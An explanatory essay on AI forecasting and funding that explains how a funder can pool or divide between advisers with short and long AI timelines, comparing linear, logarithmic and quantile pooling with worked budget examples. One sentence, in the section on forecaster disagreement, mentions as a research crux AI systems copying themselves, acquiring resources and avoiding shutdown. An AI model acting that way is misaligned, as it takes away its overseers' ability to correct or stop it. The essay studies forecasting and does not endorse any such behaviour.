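# Pooling forecasts or dividing the budget: how a funder can handle advisers who disagree on AI timelines

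## What do timeline camps disagree about, and what must the funder decide?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation so much that it badly disrupts any plan maturing after it arrives. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the arrival date, with some chance for next year, some for the year after, and so on through the century and beyond. A person's credence in a claim, such as "transformative AI arrives within five years", is the probability they give it.

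AI timelines matter to anyone who funds work against existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI itself, and much of the work on them takes many years to produce results. A funder's advisers may share the goal of reducing existential risk and still disagree about whether there is that much time. Advisers with similar timelines make up a timeline camp.

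The standard tool for choosing grants under this sort of uncertainty is expected value. To calculate it, a funder lists the ways things could go, multiplies the grant's value in each case by the probability they assign to that case, and adds up the products. For example, a grant might be worth 10 units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. An adviser who gives late arrival a 90% chance would calculate an expected value of 9. One who gives it a 20% chance would calculate 2, and would probably rather fund something else.

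### How far apart the forecasts are

Among well-known forecasting groups, the AI Futures Project currently has some of the shortest timelines. It wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, and published its newest numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). The AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give much longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, falls somewhere between, as does the philosopher Toby Ord in his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, which sets out his own distribution.

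| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ only the world's best human ones | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
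| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": harder tests, including a long adversarial conversation and some robotics | October 2032 |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | AI could take over the world were it misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
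| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, given arrival before 2100 |

Some of that spread comes from differing definitions. A company could do without its human researchers well before AI outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation, so two people who expect the same future could give the dates in the top and bottom rows. Ord chose his threshold because it marks the point where plans start to fail. A funder of slow work needs a date for that point, and the other thresholds are proxies for it.

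Forecasts also depend on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast how AI would develop if it progressed as fast as is technically feasible, without intervention by governments or companies. A funder has to allow for the possibility that they will intervene. Suppose an adviser gives an 80% chance of arrival within five years if nobody slows AI down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past five years. Her overall credence is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, which is the number the funder should use. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians also need adjusting because they assume that AI will reach the required threshold before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. A median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of arrival by then, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

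The date of the forecast also mattered a great deal in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for a weaker milestone, an AI coder that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Brendan Halstead put the chance of such a coder by January 2030 at 60%. Less than three months later, the whole team expected the stronger milestone, the automated researcher, in 2027.

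The biggest influence on them was a report released on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

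According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders, including a funder's advisers, therefore have to take a good deal on trust when deciding how far to revise their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the move towards shorter timelines was in the right direction, though he put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

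In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do in real work. Using results that companies have begun to publish on their models' internal work, he estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments. Extrapolations from benchmark scores imply tasks 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Whether progress is accelerating because of AI's own contribution to research or because of spending is probably the most important crux in the dispute. If AI is speeding up AI research,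 each gain helps produce the next, and much could change in five years, whereas progress driven mostly by spending would slow when spending growth slows.

Naam's short task lengths are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that fails at most hour-long jobs may still save its makers many hours by doing thousands of nine-minute ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasters had been too sceptical about progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters most of all. So an informed adviser could still favour a timeline shorter or longer than five years.

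### The camps overlap

Forecasters in both the "short" and "long" camps spread their probability widely, rather than each camp expecting AI in a particular decade. The main example in Ord's work for Forethought is Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent short-timelines forecasters. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord sorted the same distribution by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The last two add up to a 37% chance of arrival after January 2033.

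Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In 2023 he, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their probability curves had the same shape, with a fairly early peak and a long tail of later dates. The curves were stretched by different amounts but overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo has since shifted his forecast later, and Erdil has shifted his earlier.

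The November forecasts have surely moved the shortest timelines further from the others again, but they still leave room for longer ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, so the chance that it can't is also 35–65%, even before allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

Ord concludes that people should stop picking a side and hold broad timelines. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own peers are right. This is good advice for an individual, but it doesn't solve the funder's problem, because even a broad distribution puts a specific probability before any given date, and grants depend on that probability. Kokotajlo's distribution had well over half its weight before 2033, while Ord gives about 1 in 5 to the next five years.

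### Why the same aim leads to different grants

Much of the valuable work on nuclear and biological risk is slow. An arms-control verification programme needs specialists with doctorates. A new field of pathogen detection has to train its first researchers before they can train others, and someone has to reach a senior post in a health ministry before the ministry buys detectors. Ord's list of slow-maturing work, written with AI in mind, is similar: founding fields, foundational research, PhDs and careers in large organisations.

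Early transformative AI could reduce the value of this work in several ways. It might cause a catastrophe first, in which case the detectors would protect nobody. It might change governments, weapons and laboratories so much that the threat the programme was designed for no longer exists in that form. Or things might go well, and AI systems might do in a month what the new field would have done in ten years. That would be much better for the world, but the grant would still have achieved very little.

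Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from plan to influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within those five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That loss is small, and many projects would still be worthwhile after it. An adviser who puts the chance at 80% would calculate that the book keeps only 20% of its value. The two calculations differ only in that probability. Neither adviser cares less about pandemics, and they may agree exactly on how good the project would be if there were time for it.

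Factors other than the probability of arrival also matter. Ord notes that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them worth more today. In some cases this effect is larger than that of the risk of finishing too late. It is also easier to design a project for next year's world than for the world of 2040. But the benefits of slow projects can compound. Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members 17 years after Ord co-founded it in 2009. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

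So a funder would want some of each on almost anyone's timelines. thezvi makes the same point about plans in general, saying that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it collapses when 2027 passes uneventfully. The advisers disagree about how much of each the funder should want.

### Why more talking may not help

Perhaps the camps should argue until they agree, as ideal reasoners would according to a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence, and each then updates correctly on private evidence. If their resulting credences in a claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the two credences must be equal.

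To prove this, let the claim be that AI arrives within five years, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two advisers' credences in it. If these credences are common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations, M, that both advisers know they are in. In every situation in M, the first adviser would arrive at q₁, whatever she had seen. Averaging over M, the prior probability of the claim given M must therefore be q₁. The same reasoning about the second adviser shows that this probability is q₂. Since the advisers share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

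The advisers don't need to show each other their evidence for this to work. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that they only need to announce their credences back and forth, revising each time, as long as there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence. So redactions in a METR report would not stop such people from agreeing.

Timeline forecasters have been sharing their numbers with each other for years and still disagree, most likely because they start from different priors. One adviser starts from the history of general-purpose technologies, which took decades to transform economies, and treats a steep benchmark curve as a local exception. Another starts from the curve. They can read the same METR report, both update sensibly and still end up far apart. This is consistent with Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes a common prior.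 People also update imperfectly and discount opponents whose judgement they don't trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement on a related question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds about the risk. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20%, the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would judge AI systems able to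 copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

The study's group was small and chosen because its members disagreed, and the subject was catastrophe rather than arrival dates. Views on timelines may well be easier to change. Lifland's median for the automated researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of one report, and every uneventful year is some evidence too. But given the study's results, a few more meetings seem unlikely to bring a funder's advisers into agreement before the grants are due.

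### One budget, two camps

Suppose a funder has $100 million and two programmes it could fund. The fast programme helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and the slow programme helps only if it arrives later. The camp with short timelines puts the probability of arrival within five years at 80%, while the camp with long timelines puts it at 10%.

Both camps agree on what the money would do. If x is the number of millions spent on the fast programme, the result is worth √x if AI comes early and √(100 − x) if it comes late. The square root stands for diminishing returns: the best projects get money first, and a programme needs four times the budget to do twice the good. For an adviser with credence p in early arrival, the expected value of the split is

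V(x) = p√x + (1 − p)√(100 − x).

The best split is the one where moving another dollar either way gains nothing. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

p / (2√x) = (1 − p) / (2√(100 − x)),

so √x / √(100 − x) = p / (1 − p). Squaring both sides and solving for x gives the best share for the fast programme:

x / 100 = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Since both square-root curves flatten as spending rises, this point is a maximum and the only one.

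Deciding alone, the short camp would give the fast programme 0.64 / 0.68 of the budget, or about $94 million. The long camp would give it 0.01 / 0.82, or about $1 million. Because the formula squares the credences, the camps differ more in spending than in credence, but diminishing returns keep either camp from putting everything into one programme. If value rose in a straight line with spending, anyone above 50% would put the whole budget into the fast programme. For Ord's 1 in 5, the same formula gives about $6 million.

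The formula can also account for the argument that early-arrival work has more leverage. If success in the early case counts k times as much, kp replaces p in the share while 1 − p stays the same. With k = 2, Ord's figure rises from $6 million to $20 million. The running example keeps k at 1 so that the camps differ only in their credence.

Because of that one difference, each camp thinks that handing the whole budget to the other would lose about two-thirds of the good the money could do. The short camp values its own plan at 8.25 and the long camp's at 2.87, while the long camp values its own at 9.06 and the short camp's at 3.15. An even split of $50 million each is worth 7.07 whether AI comes early or late, so both camps would much prefer it to losing the whole decision to the other side.

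The funder can decide in two ways. It can pool the camps' credences into a single probability and choose the budget split with the highest expected value under that probability. Or it can let the camps bargain, with each keeping its own credence and negotiating for a share of the $100 million.

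## How are several forecasts turned into one?

The simplest method is to average the probabilities. Suppose two advisers give a claim the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the funder gives the advisers weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

With equal weights, the short camp's 80% and the long camp's 10% average to 45%.

The logarithmic pool uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% means odds of 4 and 10% means odds of 1/9. The funder raises each adviser's odds to the power of that adviser's weight and multiplies the results:

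o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂.

With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the two advisers' odds, which is the square root of their product. Here that gives √(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, or a probability of 40%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, which is how the method got its name. Both formulas extend to any number of advisers.

In the running example, the funder gives the fast programme about $40 million if it uses a probability of 45%, and about $31 million if it uses 40%. The grantees would notice the difference, but it hardly changes how much good the whole budget does. If 45% is the right probability and the funder uses 40%, the expected value falls from 7.11 to 7.07, or about half a percent.

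The choice of pool matters more when the camps are more confident. Suppose they give 90% and 2%. The linear pool is 46%. The odds are 9 and 1/49, with a geometric mean of 3/7, so the logarithmic pool is 30%. The fast programme would get $42 million under the linear pool and $16 million under the logarithmic pool, and using the wrong one would reduce the expected value by about 4.5%.

Most of that gap comes from the long camp's 2%. If the long camp lowered its forecast to 0.2%, the linear pool would fall only from 46% to 45%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 30% to 12%, leaving the fast programme less than $2 million. If the long camp gave 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever the short camp thought. But when two equally weighted advisers both stay between 10% and 90%, the two pools never differ by more than about six percentage points.

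### Pooling whole timelines

Grants produce results at different times, so a funder often needs probabilities for several periods. Suppose the two camps divide the future into early, middle and late periods, and neither thinks the middle period is likely.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Long camp | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
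| Logarithmic pool | 24% | 52% | 24% |

To form a logarithmic pool, the funder takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each period, then divides each mean by their total so that the results add up to one. The geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089 for each of the early and late periods, and 0.19 for the middle one. These total 0.369, so the pooled probability of the middle period is 0.19 / 0.369, or about 52%.

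It can be sensible for the logarithmic pool to make the middle period more likely than not, even though both camps put it at 19%, because each camp has almost ruled out the other's favourite period. If both have good reasons for that, the middle period is what remains. But if one camp is wrong, its reasons deserve little weight and the middle should stay at 19%. Using the logarithmic pool can also lead to a budget that both camps consider worse than some other budget.

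Another method is to average quantiles, which are the dates by which a forecaster sees a given chance of arrival. The funder takes the mean of the camps' 10% dates, the mean of their 20% dates, and so on. The 50% date is the median, so medians of 2030 and 2050 become 2040.

Averaging quantiles can give a very different answer from averaging probabilities, which is what the linear pool does. If one adviser is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, the linear pool gives each date a 50% chance, while the quantile average gives 2040 a 100% chance. The logarithmic pool gives no answer, because there is no date to which both advisers give a probability above zero.

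Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a smaller variance. The quantile average also did better on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, even where the averaged probabilities were already overconfident. Later evidence is mixed. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested the quantile average on 49 studies of expert judgement and, in 28 of them, rejected the hypothesis that it was statistically accurate at the 5% level.

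Taylor and Meng consider the wide spread of linear pools a significant limitation. For timeline camps it seems more like an advantage, since they disagree about which decade to plan for. Suppose the short camp gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2028 and 50% by 2030, while the long camp gives 25% by 2038 and 50% by 2050. The linear pool gives at least 25% by 2030, because it includes half of the short camp's 50%. The quantile average doesn't reach 25% until 2033, midway between 2028 and 2038, so it makes slow work look safer than the linear pool does.

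The quantile average also depends on whether the funder uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Suppose two advisers' medians are 2030 and 2050, which are 4 and 24 years from 2026. The arithmetic mean is 14 years, which gives 2040, but the geometric mean is about 10 years, which gives 2036. There is no obvious reason to prefer either mean.

### What each rule preserves

Linear pooling has a property called marginalization: the funder can merge periods before or after pooling and get the same answer. Suppose the funder in the three-period example only wants to know whether AI will come early. It could pool the forecasts for all three periods and then add the probabilities of the last two, or it could ask the camps about only "early" and "not early" from the start. Either way, the linear pool gives early arrival a probability of 40.5%.

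The logarithmic pool gives early arrival a probability of 24% if the funder pools the forecasts over three periods. With two periods, the camps' odds on early arrival are 4 to 1 and 1 to 99, and the pooled probability is only 17%. The fast programme's share of the $100 million then falls from about $9 million to $4 million, even though neither camp has changed its forecast.

Dividing the later dates more finely usually raises the logarithmic pool's probability of early arrival and never lowers it. The geometric mean of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means (a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so splitting a later period usually reduces its total before rescaling and never increases it. A member of the short camp could exploit this by suggesting a longer list of later periods. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) point out that linear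 pooling is immune to this manipulation. They also report a theorem from the early 1980s that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools both preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of each event depend solely on the advisers' probabilities for that event.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When everyone receives new evidence, the result is the same whether the advisers update before the funder pools their credences or the funder updates the pool afterwards. Suppose a report comes out in the running example, and everyone agrees that it was three times as likely to appear if AI is coming within five years as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each adviser multiplies their odds by three.

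- With the logarithmic pool, the camps' new odds are 12 and 1/3, and the geometric mean is 2, or 67%. Pooling first gives odds of 2/3, and multiplying by three gives 2 again.
- With the linear pool, the camps' new credences are 92% and 25%, which average to 59%. Pooling first gives 45%, which the report raises to 71%.

The fast programme gets $67 million at 59% and $86 million at 71%, so whoever controls the timing of the report could move $19 million. The logarithmic pool avoids this problem however strong the evidence is. If everyone multiplies their odds by L, the pooled odds are multiplied by L^w₁ × L^w₂, which equals L because the weights add up to one. The statistician Christian Genest published a general proof in 1984.

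A funder can fix the linear pool by updating the weights too. The short camp thought such a report more likely than the long camp did, by a ratio of 2.6 to 1.2 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 against 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). Multiplying the original 50:50 weights by that ratio makes them 68% and 32%. Averaging 92% and 25% with the new weights gives 71%, the same as pooling first. Linear pooling therefore agrees with Bayes' rule if the funder treats each weight as the probability that a camp is right, and revises it when that camp predicts events better or worse than its rival.

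### The dispute over which average to use

Many people who pool forecasts prefer the geometric mean of odds because it is externally Bayesian and sensitive to small probabilities. One of them gives an example in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post that argues against this method. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million.

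Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times, with nobody knowing who watched longest. Experts who have seen more evidence tend to give forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, so a pool should give extra weight to extreme forecasts. In the simulation, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings.

An objection raised in the post itself is that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to one. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Defenders reply that one can rescale the three numbers to a third each. The total is then one, but an event's probability depends on which other events the experts were asked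 about, as it did when "early" moved from 17% to 24%.

The post also argues that an extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. An expert who thinks a coin is fair will give a particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about one in a million, while someone who gives it 10% must know something remarkable about the coin. A careless extreme forecast can distort an average of log odds without limit, but one adviser among ten can never move an equally weighted average of probabilities by more than ten percentage points. This should seriously worry a funder, because few people can reliably tell a 2% chance of transformative AI from a 0.2% chance, and that difference cut the fast programme from $16 million to less than $2 million.

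There is also a positive argument for the linear pool. Suppose one expert has taken all the evidence into account correctly, the others add nothing, and the funder can't tell which expert is which. Then the linear pool gives the correct probability of early arrival, which is the chance that the short camp is right times 80%, plus the chance that the long camp is right times 10%.

A natural compromise is to use the linear pool for rival models, one of which is right, and the logarithmic pool for advisers who hold different pieces of evidence. The argument about the unknown expert supports using the linear pool for rival models, but the logarithmic pool is only roughly right for combining different evidence.

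### What to do with separate evidence

If two advisers start from the same prior and then find independent evidence, the funder should combine all of it. Write o₀ for the prior odds. Each adviser's evidence has multiplied the odds by o₁/o₀ or o₂/o₀, so the combined odds are

o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) = o₁o₂/o₀.

The right combined probability depends on the experts' prior, which neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool takes into account. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. Both pools give 25% in either case.

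The same thing can happen with the camps' 80% and 10%. If both camps started from a prior of 50%, combining their evidence would give 31%. If they both started from 10%, the long camp's evidence would have left its forecast unchanged, so the funder should accept the short camp's 80%.

Dietrich and List call this method multiplicative pooling and recommend it when advisers have private evidence. They think the logarithmic pool suits advisers who have the same information but interpret it differently. Only then should pooling leave a forecast unchanged when all the advisers share it, and only then does it make sense to assume that a piece of news reaches every adviser at once.

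The logarithmic pool can still be a decent approximation when the evidence is private. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives an example in which you see a coin land heads 70 times in 100 flips, and a colleague sees 30 heads in another 100. You each state a probability for every possible bias of the coin. Pooling these logarithmically gives the opinion of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 flips, which has the right proportion but reflects only half the evidence. Averaging the probabilities is worse, because it leaves two peaks, near 30% and 70%, when the combined flips point to about 50%.

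Similarly, in the three-period example, if the camps had started with equal probabilities for the three periods and found entirely separate evidence, the middle period should get 69%. The logarithmic pool's 52% would be too low, but much closer than the linear pool's 19%.

The logarithmic pool is sometimes exactly right. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, study people who start from the same prior, privately learn that certain possibilities are false, and then reveal their full probability distributions. Suppose two advisers each start with a probability of one third on AI coming early, in the middle or late. One learns that it won't come late and the other that it won't come early, so together they know it will come in the middle. Their distributions are now (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). The logarithmic pool puts 100% on the middle, while the linear pool puts only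 50% there. The logarithmic pool rules out any period to which either adviser gives zero probability. That is dangerous when advisers are overconfident, but it works here because each adviser knows that the period they rule out is impossible.

### Which case fits timeline camps?

Advisers who disagree on AI timelines share most of their evidence, including the same reports and benchmark results. They disagree mainly about whether to extrapolate from earlier technologies or from recent AI progress.

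Dietrich and List would favour the logarithmic pool. They defend linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a good way of using evidence, because it fails external Bayesianity. That objection is much weaker if the funder updates the weights as evidence comes in.

The camps look like rival models, one in which AI speeds up its own progress and one in which spending speeds it up. If the funder learned which was true, it would stop trusting forecasts that assumed the other, rather than conclude that AI must arrive somewhere in between. So in the three-period example, the 19% that both camps give the middle period seems more reasonable than 52%.

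The fit isn't perfect, because advisers already hedge between models. In the distribution that Ord examined, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 37% chance of arrival after January 2033. A funder could reduce this problem by asking every adviser for a forecast under each model, then averaging the forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each model is to be right.

A more basic objection to pooling is Aumann's view, quoted by Baccelli and Stewart, that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense when it is a way of exchanging information, but not when their priors simply differ, as the camps' probably do. The funder's best answer is that it has to choose a budget, not tell the camps what to believe. It doesn't know whose priors are better, and the weights express that uncertainty.

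Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) that no single method suits every occasion. One alternative they survey is to keep a range of probabilities. In the running example, the range would be 10% to 80%, and any budget for the fast programme from $1 million to $94 million would be defensible. A funder that needs one number should probably use the linear pool and calculate the logarithmic pool as a check. If the two are far apart, at least one adviser is nearly certain of something, and the funder should find out why before moving any money.

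### Choosing the weights

The weights can matter more than the formula. If the funder moves from equal weights to giving the short camp twice the weight of the long camp, the linear pool rises from 45% to 57% and the logarithmic pool from 40% to 55%. The fast programme's budget then rises from $40 million to $63 million under the linear pool, and from $31 million to $59 million under the logarithmic pool.

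Equal weights are reasonable if the funder has no idea which camp is right, but the funder must decide whether to weight the camps equally or the people. Suppose one adviser gives 80% and nine give 10%. Weighting the people equally gives 17% and puts $4 million into the fast programme. Weighting the camps equally gives 45% and $40 million. The number of advisers in each camp is informative if they reached their views independently, but much less so if the funder hired all nine from the same department.

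Track records, where they exist, are a better guide to how much weight each forecast should get. Nobody has a record of predicting transformative AI, but people do have records of predicting AI progress over a year or two. Todd found that superforecasters had been especially sceptical, which is some reason to give less weight to advisers who rely on them to argue for long timelines. It isn't decisive, because someone who is wrong about next year's benchmarks can still be right about the 2040s.

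Each camp's weight in a linear pool has to be the same for every period, so a funder can't rely on the short camp for early dates and the long camp for late ones. In the three-period example, taking the early figure from the short camp and the late figure from the long camp gives 80%, 19% and 80%, which add up to 179% instead of 100%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling can also go wrong when advisers share sources. Suppose two advisers start at even odds and both read a report that doubles the odds of early arrival. Each then finds separate evidence that doubles the odds again, so both report odds of 4, or 80%. Counting the report once and each private finding once gives the correct odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 89%. Multiplicative pooling counts the report twice and gives odds of 16, or 94%. The linear and logarithmic pools both stay at 80%, because they in effect count the report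 once but only one of the two private findings.

So averaging has a drawback even when it avoids double counting. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that arithmetic averages are underconfident for this sort of reason, and describes a trade-off between counting shared information too many times and giving private information too little weight. Some forecasters respond by extremizing, or pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. That would be risky with timeline camps because they share so much of their evidence.

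Averages can still double count through the weights. Say four advisers give 80% because they all rely on the same forecasting model, and two others give 10% after working independently. An equal average is 57%. But if the errors of n equally reliable advisers have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With n = 4 and ρ = 0.8, that is 1.2 advisers. Giving the four a combined weight of 1.2 against 2 for the others lowers the pool to 36%, and the fast programme's budget falls from $63 million to $24 million. Nobody can measure ρ precisely for timelines, but even a rough guess is better than treating the four as independent.

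Repeated pooling can also count the same evidence twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each flip a coin, pool their opinions multiplicatively, then flip and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. The first flips count in both rounds, so the two end up with the opinion of someone who has seen two heads in six flips, when they have seen one head in four. A funder that pools every year would make the same mistake if its advisers had adjusted their own forecasts to last year's pooled one. To avoid this, it can ask them each year what they have learned since the last round and where they learned it.

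## Do pooled forecasts come closer to the truth?

Researchers compare forecasts by scoring them once the answers are known. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

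The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens scores 4.6, and one who gives it 0.01% scores 9.2, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1.

Under either score, an average of several forecasts does at least as well as its typical member. Take the short camp's 80% and the long camp's 10%, which average to 45%:

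| | Short camp | Long camp | Average of the two scores | Score of the 45% pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI within five years | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.425 | 0.3025 |
| AI later | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.2025 |

The pool wins by 0.1225 in both rows. That number is the variance of the two forecasts: each is 35 percentage points from the average, and 0.35² = 0.1225. The general rule, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from a 1994 paper on neural networks, is

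(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where y is the outcome, pᵢ is each adviser's forecast and p̄ is their average. To prove it, write each adviser's error as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), square it and average over the advisers. The cross terms vanish because the deviations from an average add up to zero. The log score has no such neat formula, but it is also convex (its graph bends upwards), and that is enough to guarantee that the average does no worse than the typical member.

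This guarantees only that the pool does at least as well as an adviser picked at random would on average. If AI comes early, the pool scores 0.30 and the short camp 0.04, so a funder who knew which camp to trust should use that camp's forecast instead. The formula also doesn't mean that a funder should look for advisers who disagree more, because adding someone who guesses wildly increases the average error as well as the spread. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites forecasting data in which the crowd's error tended to be larger when the spread was greater.

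Which pool does better also depends on the score. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden describe their result that the pool with the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting a random expert is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the log score. A funder, though, cares about how much good its money does. In the running example, the pool with the best guarantee by that measure is about 47%, which puts $44.5 million into the fast programme. Regardless of when AI arrives, that budget does 1.27 units more good than the funder could expect from handing everything to a randomly chosen camp. The linear pool's 45% is closer to this 47% than the logarithmic pool's 40% is.

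### Tests on human forecasters

In the best-known comparison, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled the forecasts of over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median, and an extremized version, which raised the pooled odds to a power greater than one, had the best score. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, found that correcting each person's forecasts for miscalibration and then averaging the log odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging.

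A later, informal analysis used 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. It compared the pools with and without extra weight for recent forecasts. These are the Brier scores:

| | Equal weights | More weight for recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |

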